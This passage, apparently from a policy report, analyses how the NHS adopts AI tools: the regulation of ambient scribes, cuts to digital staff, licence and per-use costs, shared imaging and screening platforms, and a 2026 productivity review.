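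The point about summaries is sound, because clinicians in the Great Ormond Street study complained more about omissions than inventions. But the old rule offered less protection than it might seem. Only devices in Class IIa or above need a certificate from an outside body, so a company could register a Class I product without an independent check of its accuracy. The NHS has mainly lost the protection of the duties that come with making a medical device, such as reporting serious incidents to the regulator.

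That leaves trusts to find the errors. Boards must already monitor risks and benefits, but in April NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* listed guidance on evaluation and monitoring among documents still to be published in 2026 and 2027. Many trusts had struggled to monitor chest X-ray AI even with a national template. Incident reports will not be enough, because staff can report only the mistakes they notice, and a missing sentence is easy to overlook.

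The new guidance covers only ambient voice technology, so the rules for chest X-ray software and AI triage stay as they were.

### Cuts to digital posts

All of this work needs staff. *Plug us back in*, Ryan's spring 2026 article for the health managers' union Managers in Partnership (MiP), described the NHS making digital specialists redundant just as ministers were asking more of them. The government was shrinking the regional integrated care boards, and only one board still had a chief digital officer. NHS England had also lost its chief data officer and chief technology officer.

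NHS England said digital leadership would pass from the boards to trusts and regional teams over time. Tom Micklewright, a GP who led digital work for the Cheshire and Merseyside board, said the boards had orders to drop their digital work but had nobody to pass it to. GP practices were in a particularly awkward position because the support units many relied on were closing too.

MiP represents people whose jobs were at risk, Ryan did not give a total for the posts lost, and several of the managers spoke anonymously. But other evidence supports their accounts. In a survey of NHS digital leaders that Digital Health published in December 2025, almost two-thirds felt unprepared to deliver the digital parts of the 10 Year Health Plan, and 96% said workforce pressures were holding back progress. NHS England warned of a 35% vacancy rate in its internal delivery plan.

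The same leaders put preparing for AI at the bottom of their priorities. Karl Grundy, Digital Health's chief executive, explained that some organisations were still installing electronic patient records, and thought an AI system was pointless without one. Managers outside technology departments told Ryan about wifi that did not work through walls and computers that took ten minutes to start, which makes note-taking software of little use to a doctor if the patient arrives before the computer is ready.

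Clinicians need time as well. Micklewright said he could not make sure an AI tool was safe in a lunch break because it was "a lengthy bit of work". Pritesh Mistry of The King's Fund said people don't use a technology if they have no time to train on it or try it out.

Mistry also named Alder Hey, Leeds Teaching Hospitals and Great Ormond Street as organisations that had done more with technology after investing in their own digital staff, skills and equipment. Some of the most encouraging results for note-taking software come from the same three, so a hospital that has just lost its digital team is likely to see weaker results.

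The July plan answered one of the complaints. Micklewright had said that NHS England was telling GPs to start using AI without saying which systems to use or how to pay for them. NHS England has since named its priorities and funded some of them, but money for software does not replace the people who install it.

### "Groundhog Day" and the bill after the first year

An unnamed participant told a meeting of NHS and government digital leaders in Manchester, "I think we are in Groundhog Day" with AI, referring to the film in which a man relives the same day over and over. The participant added that the service was following "a blueprint for messing this up". Global Government Forum's *‘Groundhog Day’* (2026), published on 23 July, attributes the warning to NHS leaders in its headline, but the phrase came from this one person.

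Others at the meeting were more positive and pointed to the stroke software as a success. Their complaints were mostly practical. One compared the NHS to a child in a sweet shop, with "everyone's trying little bits everywhere", which describes pilotitis fairly well. Several worried that managers would fill the time saved by note-taking software with more patients, leaving clinicians with no break between demanding conversations.

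The least discussed problem was the cost of keeping the tools. One participant doubted that anyone knew what AI would cost in five years, because suppliers were starting to charge by use. If a supplier charged 50p per consultation, a pilot covering 2,000 appointments would cost £1,000. A hospital with 400,000 appointments a year would pay £180,000 annually if its doctors used the software in 90% of them. A more successful rollout would therefore cost more, and the time saved on notes does not produce cash to cover the bill.

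Copilot carries a similar risk. Constantin gives the usual price as $30 per person a month. If the national deal ended and a trust had to pay that price for 2,000 licences, it would owe $720,000 a year. It would probably negotiate a discount, but by then its staff might be used to the software, which would make it hard for the trust to refuse to pay.

A long contract can protect a hospital from price rises, but Mistry warned that a five-year deal could leave it with outdated technology after two years. The safest contract would probably fix the price but let the hospital leave early.

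Participants at the meeting also criticised a condition on money from the frontline productivity programme, the part of the £10 billion plan that includes note-taking software. Organisations that receive the money must show productivity benefits in the first year. Nearly two-thirds of the trusts in the AI Diagnostic Fund would have failed to meet this condition, because their software was not live a year after ministers allocated the money. The condition discourages hospitals from buying software and leaving it unused, but it also favours tools that save time quickly over those that might improve care more slowly.

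It is also unclear who should get the credit for savings. At a board meeting in February, NHS England raised the possibility of changing who "owns" the benefits of technology, according to HTN's *NHS England board updates on productivity, league tables reporting, and digital funding* (2026). This matters when a hospital pays for software but the savings appear elsewhere.

### Shared platforms for imaging and screening

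Hospitals would need fewer specialists if they did not each have to connect every tool separately. NHS England has been working on two platforms that would let hospitals share this work.

The AI Deployment Platform is a central hub meant to help AI tools for reading X-rays and scans get past the pilot stage. Once a hospital has connected its image archive to the hub, it should be able to use several companies' tools without engineers building a new connection for each one. That would have removed one of the main causes of delay in the AI Diagnostic Fund. But in late May 2026, nearly three years into the fund, the hub was still a pilot. NHS England's *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Platform Pilot* described an evaluation of whether it was effective, but gave no results.

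The second platform, AIR-SP, is for research on AI in screening programmes. In September 2025 the UK government announced in *AI to be trialled at unprecedented scale across NHS screening* that it would cost nearly £6 million and take about two years to build. Researchers should be able to use it in 2027, so no results are due yet.

Researchers who want to test an AI tool at several hospitals now have to pay for temporary IT systems at each one, which can cost up to £3.5 million per study. AIR-SP will hold many tools in one place, with secure connections to every trust. The government expects this to save £2 million to £3 million on each large study. If it does, the platform would pay for itself after two or three such studies. The first study to use it will be a breast screening trial involving nearly 700,000 women.

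The government also said that 90% of AI tools were "stuck in pilot phases" because hospitals relied on temporary IT. It gave no source for the figure, and the explanation is too simple, because earlier tools also stalled over funding, local paperwork and evidence. AIR-SP should make it much cheaper to find out whether a screening tool works. If one does, hospitals will still need a contract, staff and a budget to use it routinely.

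### The Budget review and NHS productivity

On 28 October the chancellor, John Healey, announced a review of NHS productivity and AI "so staff can spend time with patients, not admin". *Budget 2026* (Pye, 2026) reported that the review was part of a "digital overhaul" of government intended to reduce spending. These two aims conflict to some extent, because nurses spending more time with patients does not cut the wage bill.

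Healey also announced £140 million for British AI companies whose products the NHS will use, and said he wanted patients' data to stay in the UK. The NHS's largest recent AI purchase was from an American company, Microsoft, and another American company, IBM, is helping to develop the App.

Five weeks before the review came out, a commission set up by the Health Foundation published *Breaking the cycle* (2026), on the conditions for lasting productivity growth in the NHS.

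In November the Institute for Government's *Performance Tracker 2026* (2026) concluded that NHS performance had stabilised under Labour, but that the government was making so many competing demands on the service that it was unlikely to achieve any of its goals. That conclusion covers the whole NHS, and AI is only a small part of it. But a hospital told to cut waiting lists, reorganise and save money at the same time will find it harder to spare staff for a new tool. The 2025 edition had blamed years of cuts to capital budgets for leaving most public services with outdated IT, which it said had damaged productivity.

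The government requires NHS productivity to rise by 2% a year. *Productivity plan* (O'Mahony, 2026), a paper for NHS England's board, divided the work into two parts. Hospitals would first return to their 2019/20 productivity level through better day-to-day management, with the weakest catching up with the rest. Technology would then help them go further.

Healey's reviewers will be able to use NHS England's monthly productivity figures for each trust. Digital Health's *NHS productivity data to track trusts’ digital and tech adoption* reported that NHS England began publishing these figures in February and that they include how much digital adoption is contributing. It also reported that waiting lists had improved by 2.5% to 3% at organisations connected to all the App's core services. Better-run hospitals may have connected first, so the App did not necessarily cause the improvement.

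The monthly figures could provide a rough test of the claims for Copilot. The claimed saving of 43 minutes is nearly 10% of a seven-and-a-half-hour working day. If 505,000 people, more than a third of the workforce, each saved that much, they would free about 3.5% of all NHS staff time, well above the productivity target for a year. If staff used even half of that time for extra care, productivity should rise noticeably faster at the trusts that received their licences first.
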